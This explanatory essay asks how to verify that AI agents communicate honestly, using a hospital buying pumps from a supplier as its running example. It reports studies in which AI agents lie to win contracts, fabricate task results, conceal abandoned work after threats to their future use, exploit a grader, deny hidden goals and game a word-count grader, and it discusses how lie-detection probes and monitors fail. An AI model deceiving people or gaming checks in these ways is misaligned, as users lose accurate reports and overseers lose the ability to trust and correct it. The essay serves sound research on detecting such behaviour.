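4. The hospital can conclude that any supplier that stays silent has a 2-hour battery.

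The hospital thus learns the truth even though no rule requires suppliers to disclose it. But the argument fails if some suppliers have no certificate. Suppose half of them have none, regardless of how long their batteries last. If suppliers with certificates for 2 or 4 hours stay silent, the hospital can't distinguish them from suppliers without certificates. It would expect about 5.1 hours from a silent supplier, so a supplier with a 4-hour battery has no reason to show its certificate.

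Sobel notes that the argument also requires both sides to agree on what counts as better. If some wards want a heavy, stable pump and others a light one, a supplier that doesn't mention the weight isn't necessarily hiding something bad. And the evidence has to be hard to forge. An AI system can produce a convincing picture of a certificate in seconds, so the hospital needs a way to check where a certificate came from, such as a cryptographic signature.

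### Dealing with the same agent again

A supplier that expects more orders has a further reason to be honest, because the hospital can take its business elsewhere after a lie. Suppose that each honest order earns the supplier v, a lie earns it an extra d, and the chance of another order after each one is δ. If the hospital detects a lie with probability q and then stops buying, honesty pays when

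d < qδv / (1 − δ).

The right side is the future profit the supplier can expect to lose by lying. If v is $200 and δ is 90%, the future orders are worth $1,800, so a lie that saves the supplier a $600 penalty is profitable only if the hospital would catch fewer than one in three such lies. If δ falls to 70%, the future orders are worth only about $467, so the same lie is profitable even if the hospital is sure to catch it.

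Reputation therefore fails when the relationship is likely to end soon, when lies are hard to detect or when a single lie is valuable enough. It also fails if the supplier can return under another name, which is easier for software than for a factory. Even a sincere supplier could lose its reputation if the hospital treated every honest mistake as a lie.

A proposal to cooperate over the long run isn't fully credible either. Farrell and Rabin describe two firms that could both profit by restricting output, with each threatening to stop if the other cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, the proposal is self-committing, but it isn't self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to restrict output in the first round.

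Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested what happens when agents can see how truthful their neighbours have been. In their sustainability game, 20 GPT-5 mini agents built up industry and weapons, attacked their neighbours and drew on a shared environment. If they exhausted the environment, they all lost. Before each round, an agent could announce whom it would attack next, if anyone. In some runs, the agents saw a summary of how well each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions.

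Without any permission to lie, 44% of announcements didn't match what the agent did next. This rose to 65% when the instructions said that lying was allowed. The record of truthfulness left the overall rate about the same, but the agents broke fewer promises of peace, which had been rare to begin with (0.4% to 2% of announcements). The record also had a marked effect on the environment:

| | Without a record | With a record |
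|---|---|---|
| Environment left at the end, no permission to lie | 40% | 54% |
| Environment left at the end, permission to lie | 46% | 61% |
| Runs in which the environment collapsed | 13% | 0% |

Most of the mismatches were threats that an agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different target from the one it had named. Bhandary and colleagues count all of these as lies, even if the agent had changed its mind, so 44% is probably too high an estimate of insincerity. A neighbour also has little reason to punish an agent for not attacking it. A broken promise of peace does much more harm, which may be why the record affected those promises most. A hospital might likewise do better to record which of a supplier's false statements harmed it than to keep a single accuracy score.

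### Bidders that learned to mislead

In September a Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), described agents that lied about their capabilities to win a simulated business tender and lied more when told to try again. The experiment comes from *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The news report covers only the Chinese models, but *Evolving Deception* also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which behaved much the same way.

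In each of 50 scenarios, two agents competed for a contract. Each had a private profile that set out its real capabilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client, which saw only what the bidders said, and also an auditor, which could compare their claims with the profiles. After a session, the bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. The table shows results for agents whose instructions didn't mention deception:

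| Model | Bids won, before → after | Turns containing deception, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |

In Ying and colleagues' study, the agents became both more deceptive and more successful after their instructions were rewritten. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins contracts, but the results don't show that one change caused the other. Before the rewrite, the agents already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions and still won very few contracts. The new instructions may also have made them more persuasive in other ways.

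The researchers also guided some agents towards honesty, and Gemini then won every contract. But the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from these Gemini agents, compared with about 3.7 from agents that had revised their instructions without guidance. The guided agents were therefore not honest, so the experiment can't show how well an honest bidder would have done. The claim that deceptive strategies transfer better to new situations rests on only nine scenarios.

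The bidders were in the same position as Sally when she wants the demanding job whatever her ability. Each wanted the contract regardless of what it could deliver, and could claim anything without penalty. The client couldn't check the claims, and the bidders had no lasting reputation to protect, a limitation that Ying and colleagues acknowledge. A client that understood this would have given the claims very little weight. GPT-4o had only the claims to go on, so it chose whichever bidder made the more convincing ones. A hospital that asked for verifiable certificates and held back part of the price until delivery would reward different bids, and agents that revised their own instructions could then learn different lessons from winning.

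## Methods for checking that a speaker is honest

A hospital that asks bidders for certificates needs a way to check them. It may want to know who sent a message, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether it is true, whether the sender believes it, and whether it is misleading. Cryptography largely settles the first two questions, but the other three are harder.

### Who sent the message, and whether it changed

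A digital signature lets the receiver check both who sent a message and whether anyone changed it. The supplier's agent has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. It computes a hash of the message "The pump for ward 3 is ready", uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, and sends the message and signature. The hospital's agent uses the public key to check that the signature matches the message. If someone changes "ward 3" to "ward 8" on the way, the hash changes and the check fails.

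The check shows that someone with the supplier's private key signed exactly these words. The hospital still needs a reliable source for the public key, and the message should include an order number and a date so that nobody can reuse it for a later order. A false claim can also carry a valid signature, but the signature lets the hospital prove later who made the claim.

Hardware attestation can show which program wrote the message, which a signature alone does not. The supplier runs its agent on a chip that contains a private key from the manufacturer. The chip computes a hash of the program it has loaded. The hospital sends a new random number, which the chip signs together with the hash to prove that the answer is new. If the hash matches that of a program an independent auditor has examined, the hospital knows that the supplier is running that program.

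Wooldridge's method for verifying agents lacked this assurance. For an LLM agent, the hash could cover the model and its standing instructions, so the hospital could confirm that nobody had added "announce pumps early" since the audit. The hospital would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the auditor, and it wouldn't know how the model would behave in situations the auditor never tried.

### What cryptography can prove about the content

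Sometimes a supplier is willing to prove a fact but not to reveal the data behind it. A cryptographic commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so the supplier can show the data later but can't change it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier can convince the hospital that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

Suppose a laboratory finds that a pump's battery lasts 10 hours. The supplier wants to prove that it lasts at least 8 hours but keep the exact figure from its competitors. A simple protocol in the spirit of a zero-knowledge proof needs only a signature and a hash function H, which anyone can compute but nobody can feasibly reverse:

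1. The laboratory picks a long random number r and gives it to the supplier in private.
2. It applies H to r ten times, once for each hour. It signs the result, H¹⁰(r), together with the pump's serial number. This certificate commits the supplier to the figure of 10 hours without showing it.
3. The hospital asks for proof of at least 8 hours. The supplier applies H to r twice and sends H²(r).
4. The hospital applies H another eight times, gets H¹⁰(r) and sees that it matches the certificate.

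If the battery had lasted only 6 hours, the certificate would contain H⁶(r). The supplier would then need a number that gives r after two applications of H, and it has no feasible way to find one. The hospital learns only that the battery lasted at least 8 hours, because H²(r) looks like any other random number.

More general zero-knowledge proofs can cover almost any computation. A supplier could keep its test records private and still prove that it had calculated a failure rate from them correctly. In principle, it could also prove that a particular model wrote a particular message, although producing the proof takes far more computing power than writing the message.

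All these methods prove facts about data and computation, but they can't show that the data matched the world when someone recorded it. If the technician tested the wrong pump or typed "10" instead of "1", the hospital's check would still succeed, so at some point a person or a sensor has to examine the pump. The problem resembles Harnad's dictionary, in which symbols lead only to other symbols.

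### Independent sources and peers

The hospital can therefore look for a source that has its own contact with the pump, such as the inspector's register or a technician in the warehouse. How much a source adds depends on how it makes mistakes. Suppose that the hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that the pump is ready. The register shows "ready" for 95% of ready pumps and 10% of unready ones. If it shows "ready" for this pump, the probability rises to

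(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10) ≈ 96%.

A second source that is equally reliable and makes errors independently would raise the probability from 96% to 99.5%. If the second source only copies the register, the probability stays at 96%.

The best way to check an agent's claims about its own work is often to compare them with the record of what it did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 office and household tasks, such as returning purchases and sorting email, and added pressures such as broken tools, orders from a supposed authority or threats to the agent's future use. Another LLM then compared what each agent told the user with what its tools had returned. Among runs with a clear verdict, it found deception in none of the 472 by Claude Opus 5 and in 24.8% of the 459 by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

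In one task, an agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file with the label's original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task. Only the record of its actions revealed that its report was false, and a hospital seldom sees its supplier's records. The hospital could require access to signed logs in the contract, but a log of the agent's actions wouldn't show whether the stock list the agent had read was correct.

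Other agents may also notice a false claim. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked together on 71 mathematical conjectures. Their instructions forbade cheating. One agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the program that graded the proofs, and the method spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. About 14% of the agents cheated. Around a quarter began to audit other agents' results, boycott them or file complaints.

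This shows that agents can catch each other's false results even when they run on the same model and nobody has told them to act as inspectors. But these agents had an unusual advantage, because a formal proof contains everything another agent needs to check it. An agent at another hospital can't inspect the supplier's pump by reading the supplier's text. Most of the agents also reported nothing, so a hospital shouldn't assume that silence from a supplier's other customers means all is well. It should check complaints too, since a rival supplier could make false ones.

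### Questioning the sender

When the hospital has no independent source, it can question the supplier's agent. It might ask for the certificate number, the inspector's name and the time of the test, then ask again in different words. It could also ask the supplier's warehouse agent the same questions separately. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. A conflict doesn't prove that an agent lied, because an LLM may misread its records or change its answer when a question is reworded.

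Consistent answers don't prove honesty. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 agents an ordinary task and a second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told them to keep the second goal confidential. The agents never admitted it when the researchers asked directly whether they had a hidden goal.

MASK asked neutral questions, but a hospital can't easily do that either, because it usually meets its supplier's agent only when the supplier has something to gain. Questions are most useful when the answers give the hospital something to check, such as a certificate number in the inspector's register.

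### Reading belief from a model's internal states

With access to the model itself, an observer could look for signs of lying in the vectors it computes as it writes. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns one of these vectors into a score. Researchers typically train one as follows:

1. They pair the same statements with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to deceive.
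2. For each case, they record an internal vector h, often averaged over the words of the statement.
3. They fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score w · h + b is high for the deceptive cases and low for the honest ones.
4. They choose a threshold for raising an alarm, such as one that flags 1% of ordinary replies.

Probes take little compute to run. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) add that probes might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text. If probes were reliable, an observer with access to a model could test FIPA's sincerity condition, which Singh considered untestable.

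Researchers often measure a probe's accuracy by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B. In one of their tests, the model plays a trader who acts on inside information and hides this from a manager. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

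Probes have often done much worse on lies that differ from those in their training data. Al Zami and colleagues describe a test in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show that it does know. A standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 there, so it usually scored the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. A similar probe that read a deeper layer ranked the answers well, but it caught none of the lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

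One explanation is that a probe can learn to recognise the instruction to lie instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes could tell which instruction a model had received even when its reply contained no claim that could be true or false. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly (0.90 to 1.00), but was much closer to guessing on lies told without an instruction (0.53 to 0.72). The hospital would need to detect both kinds of lie, since a supplier's agent might lie to save money without being told to.

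A probe's performance depends heavily on its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes and found that they differed mainly in their training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) attribute 70.6% of the variation in performance to the instructions used in training. A single general probe improved accuracy by 0.032 on a scale like AUROC's. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception with hindsight improved it by 0.108, but a hospital can't do this if it doesn't know how its supplier might lie.

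Newer results are more encouraging. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger, nonlinear probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. They then tested the probes on two models that gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, although one of them did have it. The best probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995, and caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

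Because the wording was the same, the probe must have detected something beyond the words. But the two models had different training, so it might have detected the goal itself rather than the lie about it. Al Zami and colleagues tried a related comparison within single models, using identical denials of knowledge. Their method clearly separated lies from honest denials in two models, did so narrowly in a third and failed in a fourth.

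### What counts as an example of deception

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need cases that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough of these cases.

One concern is that apparent deception may be a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, without any thought of what its owner will believe. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may likewise have learned to respond to the name, without considering what that person will believe.

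A model may also be playing a role. One MASK prompt casts it as a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with "I snap to attention" and then described its own face and posture, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

When the researchers told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but sincere.

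Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements that a model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues expect similar problems with that approach, because researchers still have to decide what the model believes and whether fiction counts as falsehood. The hospital should care most about whether the detector's accuracy was measured on cases like its own, in which a model is selling pumps. Tests in which a model plays a secret agent are not much like that.

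### Signs of deception before the lie

A model might also show signs of a coming lie while it is still working. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, looked for such signs in an agent running on Qwen3-14B. They gave the agent tasks that it couldn't complete as asked, for example because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The agent wasn't told to deceive, but it made something up in some runs and reported the problem in others.

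For each run, the researchers found the first step that revealed whether the agent would deceive, and used only the internal vectors from earlier steps. They trained a detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500, half of them deceptive. Its AUROC was 0.894 when it used every earlier step and 0.904 when it left out the last seven. But detectors that used only the first step of a run performed close to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.512. After ten steps, the average was 0.800.

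The deception therefore seems to take shape during the task. The signal also has some influence on what the agent does. Shifting the agent's internal vectors towards those from honest runs reduced the share of deceptive outcomes from 50% to 27%. However, 13 of the 48 honest runs that the detector had wrongly flagged didn't stay honest after the shift.

The study labels runs by the agent's actions rather than its intentions, so the vectors might represent either a plan to deceive or a tendency to guess or improvise when stuck, which later leads to a false report. The study also tested only one family of models.

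### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest statements if lies are rare. Suppose that one statement in 1,000 is a lie, and that a detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements. Among 100,000 statements, it will produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest statements | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

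Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged statements, about 9%, are lies. A hospital that cancelled an order whenever a statement was flagged would wrongly cancel about ten orders for each one it cancelled correctly.

The alarm still raises the probability of a lie from 0.1% to about 9%, which may justify a telephone call to the inspector. If a second check is equally accurate and makes its errors independently, about 90% of the statements that both checks flag are lies. Two probes on the same model would probably share many of their errors, so the call is likely to help more than a second probe would.

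The share of flagged statements that are lies depends heavily on how common lies are. If one statement in ten is a lie, that share is 91%. The hospital would therefore do better to use a detector on messages that the supplier has a reason to falsify, such as those that prevent a late penalty.

A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly when its threshold is set to allow few false alarms. A probe that Zhang and colleagues trained to spot false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but with a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 19% of the runs that contained such claims. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors with thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each set, and every detector missed more than half of the lies on every model.

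### Training models to report their own misconduct

Another approach is to train models to admit what they have done. Li, Phuong and Tan fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. None of the conversations concerned secret goals. When they repeated their test with hidden goals, the model now almost always admitted to having one, despite instructions to keep it confidential, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't. Further questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The training made the model more likely to admit the goal but no less likely to pursue it.

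OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method built into a model's main training. After answering, the model writes a separate confession in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed them. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting misconduct doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

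*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this could work even if the model can fool the grader. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. If a false confession would also have a 50% chance of fooling the grader, the model does better to confess truthfully as long as the grader accepts true confessions more than half the time. Getting a true confession accepted should be easy, because the model can show exactly how it cheated.

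An OpenAI experiment supports this argument. OpenAI trained a model with a grader that was bad at counting words, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that was supposed to have 12 words, whatever its actual length. As training went on, the model's answers fooled the grader more often. Its confessions still became more accurate, even though an equally weak grader judged them.

In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher (8.8% if the model broke instructions half the time). OpenAI found that most of the missing confessions came from confusion, not an attempt to mislead. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about everything on the list but not mention a problem nobody thought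 to ask about.

### Access to another company's model

Probes need access to a model's internal vectors, and confessions need a developer that has trained the model to give them. A hospital usually has neither for its supplier's agent. The supplier may rent its model from a developer that doesn't let customers see its internal vectors. A supplier that owns its model has reasons to keep it private, because the model is valuable and its context may include other customers' orders or the lowest price the supplier would accept. The supplier could also withhold a confession it receives.

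Zhang and colleagues trained their probe without access to the original model's internals. They ran transcripts of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash, a model whose internals anyone can examine, and read its vectors instead. A hospital could do something similar with its supplier's messages, but the vectors would show how the second model represents the conversation, not what the supplier's agent believed. Zhang and colleagues' transcripts included the results from the agents' tools, which the hospital wouldn't have. If the only evidence of a lie is in the supplier's stock list, a model that hasn't seen the list can't detect the lie.

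An independent auditor could run a probe inside the supplier's system and sign the result, while hardware attestation shows that the supplier hasn't replaced the audited software. The hospital would then get an answer without seeing the model, but the answer would contain any errors the probe made.

### True statements that mislead

A supplier's agent that writes "It passed its electrical test this morning" about a pump with no certificate can still pass most of these checks. The signature is valid, the laboratory confirms the test and the agent believes what it wrote. Hollinsworth and colleagues say their probes don't aim to detect statements that are misleading but true.

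To recognise a misleading omission, a checker has to know what the sender left out. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It made the additions but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future use. It then marked the task as complete and reported only the additions. The auditor could identify this as concealment because it had the original request and the full record. The probes were hardly tested on deception by omission alone, because 37 of the 39 deceptive runs in their test contained an outright false claim.

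A hospital can make omissions harder by requiring every notice to state whether the pump has a valid safety certificate and whether anything prevents its use today. This works only for problems the hospital thought to ask about.

| What the hospital wants to know | Ways to check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the message | Signature, hardware attestation | Someone has stolen the key |
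| Whether anyone altered it | Signature | The original was false |
| Whether it is true | Independent records, peers, proofs about data | The sources share an error, or someone recorded the wrong data |
| Whether the sender believes it | Questioning, probes, confessions | The agent lies consistently, the probe is wrong, or the hospital has no access |
| Whether it misleads | Specific questions, comparison with the full record | Nobody asks about the fact that matters |

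## Telling misunderstanding from deception in observed failures

Suppose the supplier's agent agrees that the pump for ward 3 will be ready at six on Friday morning, but when the hospital's van arrives at six, there is no usable pump. The agent may have used "ready" for a pump without a certificate, prepared the wrong pump, treated Friday as a target rather than a promise, lost track of the agreement, or never meant to keep it. The messages could be identical in all five cases, but the remedies differ. Defining "ready" would prevent the first failure but not the last.

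### Changing one thing at a time

A developer who can rerun the exchange can test each explanation by changing only one thing. Suppose that in the original exchange, another hospital had offered the supplier more money for the same pump.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meant something else by "ready" | Before the deal, ask both agents to describe the pump's state at six without using the word | The descriptions differ, and the agent keeps the agreement once they match |
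| It prepared the wrong pump | Write "pump 20417" instead of "the pump for ward 3" | The right pump is there at six |
| It took the agreement as tentative | Ask "Do you promise this, or is it an estimate?" | It says "an estimate", or keeps the agreement after promising |
| It lost track of the agreement | Repeat the terms just before it assigns pumps to customers | It keeps the agreement |
| It never meant to keep the agreement | Remove the other hospital's offer | It keeps the agreement only when there is no offer |

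LLM agents vary from run to run, so one success is weak evidence. If the agent breaks the original agreement 40% of the time, a rerun with no changes will succeed 60% of the time. Ten successes in a row would be much stronger evidence, because an unchanged agent would do that less than 1% of the time.

Asking for a paraphrase works only if the agents don't settle on another ambiguous phrase, such as "final check". The developer also has to ask before anything goes wrong, because a dishonest agent that has already failed to deliver can choose whichever meaning excuses the failure.

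Replacing the name with a number can fix more than an unclear reference. An agent given the number might look up the order and find the agreed time there too. The pump would then be ready at six even if the agent had originally forgotten the time.

Repeating the terms has a similar side effect, because a dishonest agent may infer from it that the hospital is paying attention. As a control, the developer could instead tell the agent, at the same point in the exchange, only that the hospital will inspect the delivery. If this helps as much as repeating the terms, the agent probably hadn't forgotten them.

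The test for deception is the hardest to interpret. If the agent keeps its promise only when there is no rival offer, the offer made a difference, but the agent might have planned to accept it all along, given in to temptation later, or lost track of the agreement while comparing prices. Changing when the offer arrives can help separate the first two explanations. An agent that hears of the offer only after making its promise can't have been planning to accept it when it promised, so if the agent breaks its promise only when it knew about the offer beforehand, an insincere promise is more likely. The developer can also ask the agent privately, as it makes the promise, what it plans to do. To check for distraction, the developer can replace the offer with one of the same length that is too low to be tempting.

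Breaking the agreement when there is no offer doesn't prove that the agent was sincere. It may have had something else to gain that the developer overlooked. It may also say "agreed" to almost any proposal out of habit, without planning to keep or break the agreement. None of the five tests identifies that case reliably.

Two changes may also each prevent the same failure. If repeating the terms cuts broken agreements from 40% to 15%, and removing the offer cuts them to 10%, the agent may have forgotten the agreement because its reasoning focused on the offer. The tests show what would have prevented the failure, which is often all a developer needs, but they don't always identify a single cause. Sometimes the results do distinguish between causes. When Yao and colleagues let agents see each other's projects, misunderstandings nearly disappeared, but agents broke agreements about as often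 as before.

A hospital can't rerun its supplier's agent, but it can still use the first four tests on later orders, because they only require changes to its own messages. It has less control over what the supplier stands to gain, so it has to look for patterns across past orders. Suppose the supplier's agent has made 20 mistakes about when a pump would be ready, and 18 of them benefited the supplier. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 18 or more benefiting the supplier would be about 1 in 5,000.

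An honest agent could also produce this pattern. If it uses "ready" to mean assembled, it will always announce pumps too early, which benefits a supplier that is paid when pumps are reported ready. The hospital should therefore check orders where an early announcement earned the supplier nothing. If the agent was early just as often on those orders, a different definition is the better explanation.

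### How ambiguity protects a deceiver

A supplier that wants to deceive the hospital can exploit how hard these causes are to tell apart. Suppose announcing an uncertified pump early is worth $300 to the supplier. If its agent writes "The pump is certified", there is no certificate when the van arrives and the supplier pays a $1,000 penalty, so it loses $700 overall. If the agent writes "The pump is ready", the supplier can later claim it meant "assembled". Suppose the hospital imposes the penalty only when it is convinced that the supplier meant to mislead it, which happens 20% of the time. The expected penalty is then $200, and the supplier gains $100 on average.

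The excuse is believable because honest agents make the same mistake. The supplier could also say that its agent had taken six o'clock as an estimate or had lost part of the conversation, since LLM agents do both.

The hospital could remove the advantage by charging the same penalty for every unusable pump, whatever the reason. This is close to Singh's idea of treating messages as public commitments, and it gives an honest supplier a reason to ask what "ready" means before using the word. But suppliers would also pay for misunderstandings the hospital caused. A definition agreed in advance is fairer, but it only rules out excuses about the words it defines.

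When agents' interests conflict, a vague message may be the most precise one that the listener can believe, so vague wording is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

### How suspicion discourages questions

Clarifying questions are the obvious way to deal with ambiguity, but they are worth less to a hospital that suspects its supplier of lying. Suppose that 70% of the pumps the supplier announces are certified, and that the hospital loses $1,000 whenever it sends a van for one that isn't. It can ask "Is the pump certified?" before sending the van. An honest agent tells the truth, and a dishonest one always says yes. The question saves money only if the pump is uncertified and the agent admits it. If h is the probability that the agent is honest, the question is worth

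0.3 × h × $1,000.

That is $300 if the hospital is sure that the agent is honest, but only $150 if it thinks the chance is one in two. If the delay from asking costs $200, the hospital should stop asking once h falls below two-thirds.

A single misunderstanding could be enough to bring that about. Suppose the hospital starts out 90% sure that its supplier is honest. It expects an honest supplier to fail on 10% of orders because of misunderstandings, and a dishonest one to fail on 50%. After one failure, the probability that the supplier is honest falls to

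(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 64%.

The hospital then stops asking whether pumps are certified, even though an honest supplier's answer would have exposed the misunderstanding, so the misunderstanding is likely to cause another failure. If the hospital treats the second failure as independent of the first, its confidence in the supplier falls to 26%. That would be a mistake, because two failures caused by the same misread word are hardly stronger evidence of dishonesty than one.

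The hospital can avoid this spiral by asking for the certificate number instead, because it can check the number and so doesn't need to trust the supplier.

### Why estimates of communication failure differ

Estimates of the share of problems in multi-agent LLM systems that involve communication between agents differ by a factor of about 12. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) classified 944 problems that developers and users had reported in 21 software projects, and labelled 2.6% of them as communication issues. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,642 records of agents at work in seven systems, and classified about 32% of the failures as "inter-agent misalignment".

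Most of the 2.6% are technical faults. About half of the 25 or so reports concern badly formatted messages, and another six concern network connections. Rehman and colleagues gave each report one category, so they counted 62 problems with coordinating agents or handing over tasks as orchestration issues, and 42 cases of lost context as memory issues. Counting these as communication issues too would raise the share to about 14%.

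Even that would miss most misunderstandings, because people report a problem only if they notice it and think the software is to blame. If two agents use "ready" to mean different things, neither program shows an error. The hospital's staff would see only an empty van and would probably complain to the supplier rather than the developers of the agent software.

Cemri and colleagues looked at what the agents had written and done, so they could find failures that nobody had reported. However, their category covers much more than misunderstanding:

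| Type of inter-agent misalignment | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's actions don't match its reasoning | 13.2% |
| The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent doesn't ask for clarification when it should | 6.8% |
| The conversation starts again for no good reason | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores what another has told it | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds useful information | 0.85% |

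*ToMAS* (2026), which describes a test of how well agents track each other's minds, interprets the whole category as a failure to follow other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. That interpretation fits failures to ask for clarification. It fits the largest group, mismatches between reasoning and action, less well, because an agent can reason one way and act another without a partner. The category also leaves out lost conversation history, a relevant failure that Cemri and colleagues put under a different heading.

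One of their transcripts contains a clear misunderstanding about force, in which an agent mistakes output described as "just an example" for the result of a real test. But they also warn that failures that look alike can have different causes. The supplier's broken agreement might count as a mismatch between reasoning and action whether the agent forgot the agreement or lied about it.

### Misunderstandings that agents repair

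A count of failures leaves out the misunderstandings that agents cleared up in time. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared failed conversations with successful ones. Groups of agents, mostly three, five or seven, debated problems in areas such as medicine, finance and programming. Each agent answered, read the others' answers and could then change its own. The researchers analysed 3,211 debates that went beyond one round and ended in a wrong answer, and gave each debate every label that applied.

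They found communication failures in 14.2% of these debates, but most of these failures involved agents that contributed little or accepted weak arguments. Agents interpreted the question or its terms differently in only 98 debates (3.1%). They classified two related problems as faulty consensus. In 153 debates, the agents seemed to agree without ever resolving a real conflict, and in 55 they treated different answers as the same. Together, these three problems affected at most 9.5% of the failed debates, while 94.9% included a failure to correct an error or to keep a correction.

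Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended in the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Communication errors were more common in successful debates (34.6%) than in comparable failed ones (18.4%). They attribute this to their instructions for labeling the successful debates, which led to more minor problems being marked as errors, and they trust only the large differences. For example, agents stuck to a wrong view of the problem after a correction in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Differences in interpretation were among the easier errors to correct.

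A hospital should therefore expect some misunderstandings even when everything goes well, and pay more attention to whether the agents correct them. These debates may have made correction unusually easy, since every agent could see the others' answers and explanations. The exact rates may also differ for current models, because the agents ran on openly available models, some of them very small.

### Faults that look like lies

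The supplier's agent might also have sent a clear and honest message that changed on the way. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied this by deliberately delaying, removing or altering messages between agents in 100 tasks, including online shopping, office work and programming. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in failure. This figure measures how much harm such faults do, not how often they happen in ordinary use.

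Failures always produced some immediate sign when a message carrying finished results never arrived, but 76.2% produced none when part of a message's content was missing and the rest was still readable. Suppose the supplier's agent writes "The pump is ready, pending its certificate" and the last three words get lost. The hospital then receives a grammatical but untrue sentence and may conclude that the supplier lied. Anyone investigating a broken agreement should therefore compare the message sent with the message received before testing for other causes.

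Zhou and colleagues also tested remedies and found that resending the corrupted information didn't help, but getting fresh information from the original source did. When each agent passed its results only to the next in a chain, 3.3% of runs with a fault succeeded, compared with 53% when the agent that did the work also sent its results directly to the agent that made the final decision. Switching to a different model made much less difference. The direct route helped only if the fault hadn't reached it. In one test, the researchers corrupted every route, and all 18 runs failed even with checks in place.

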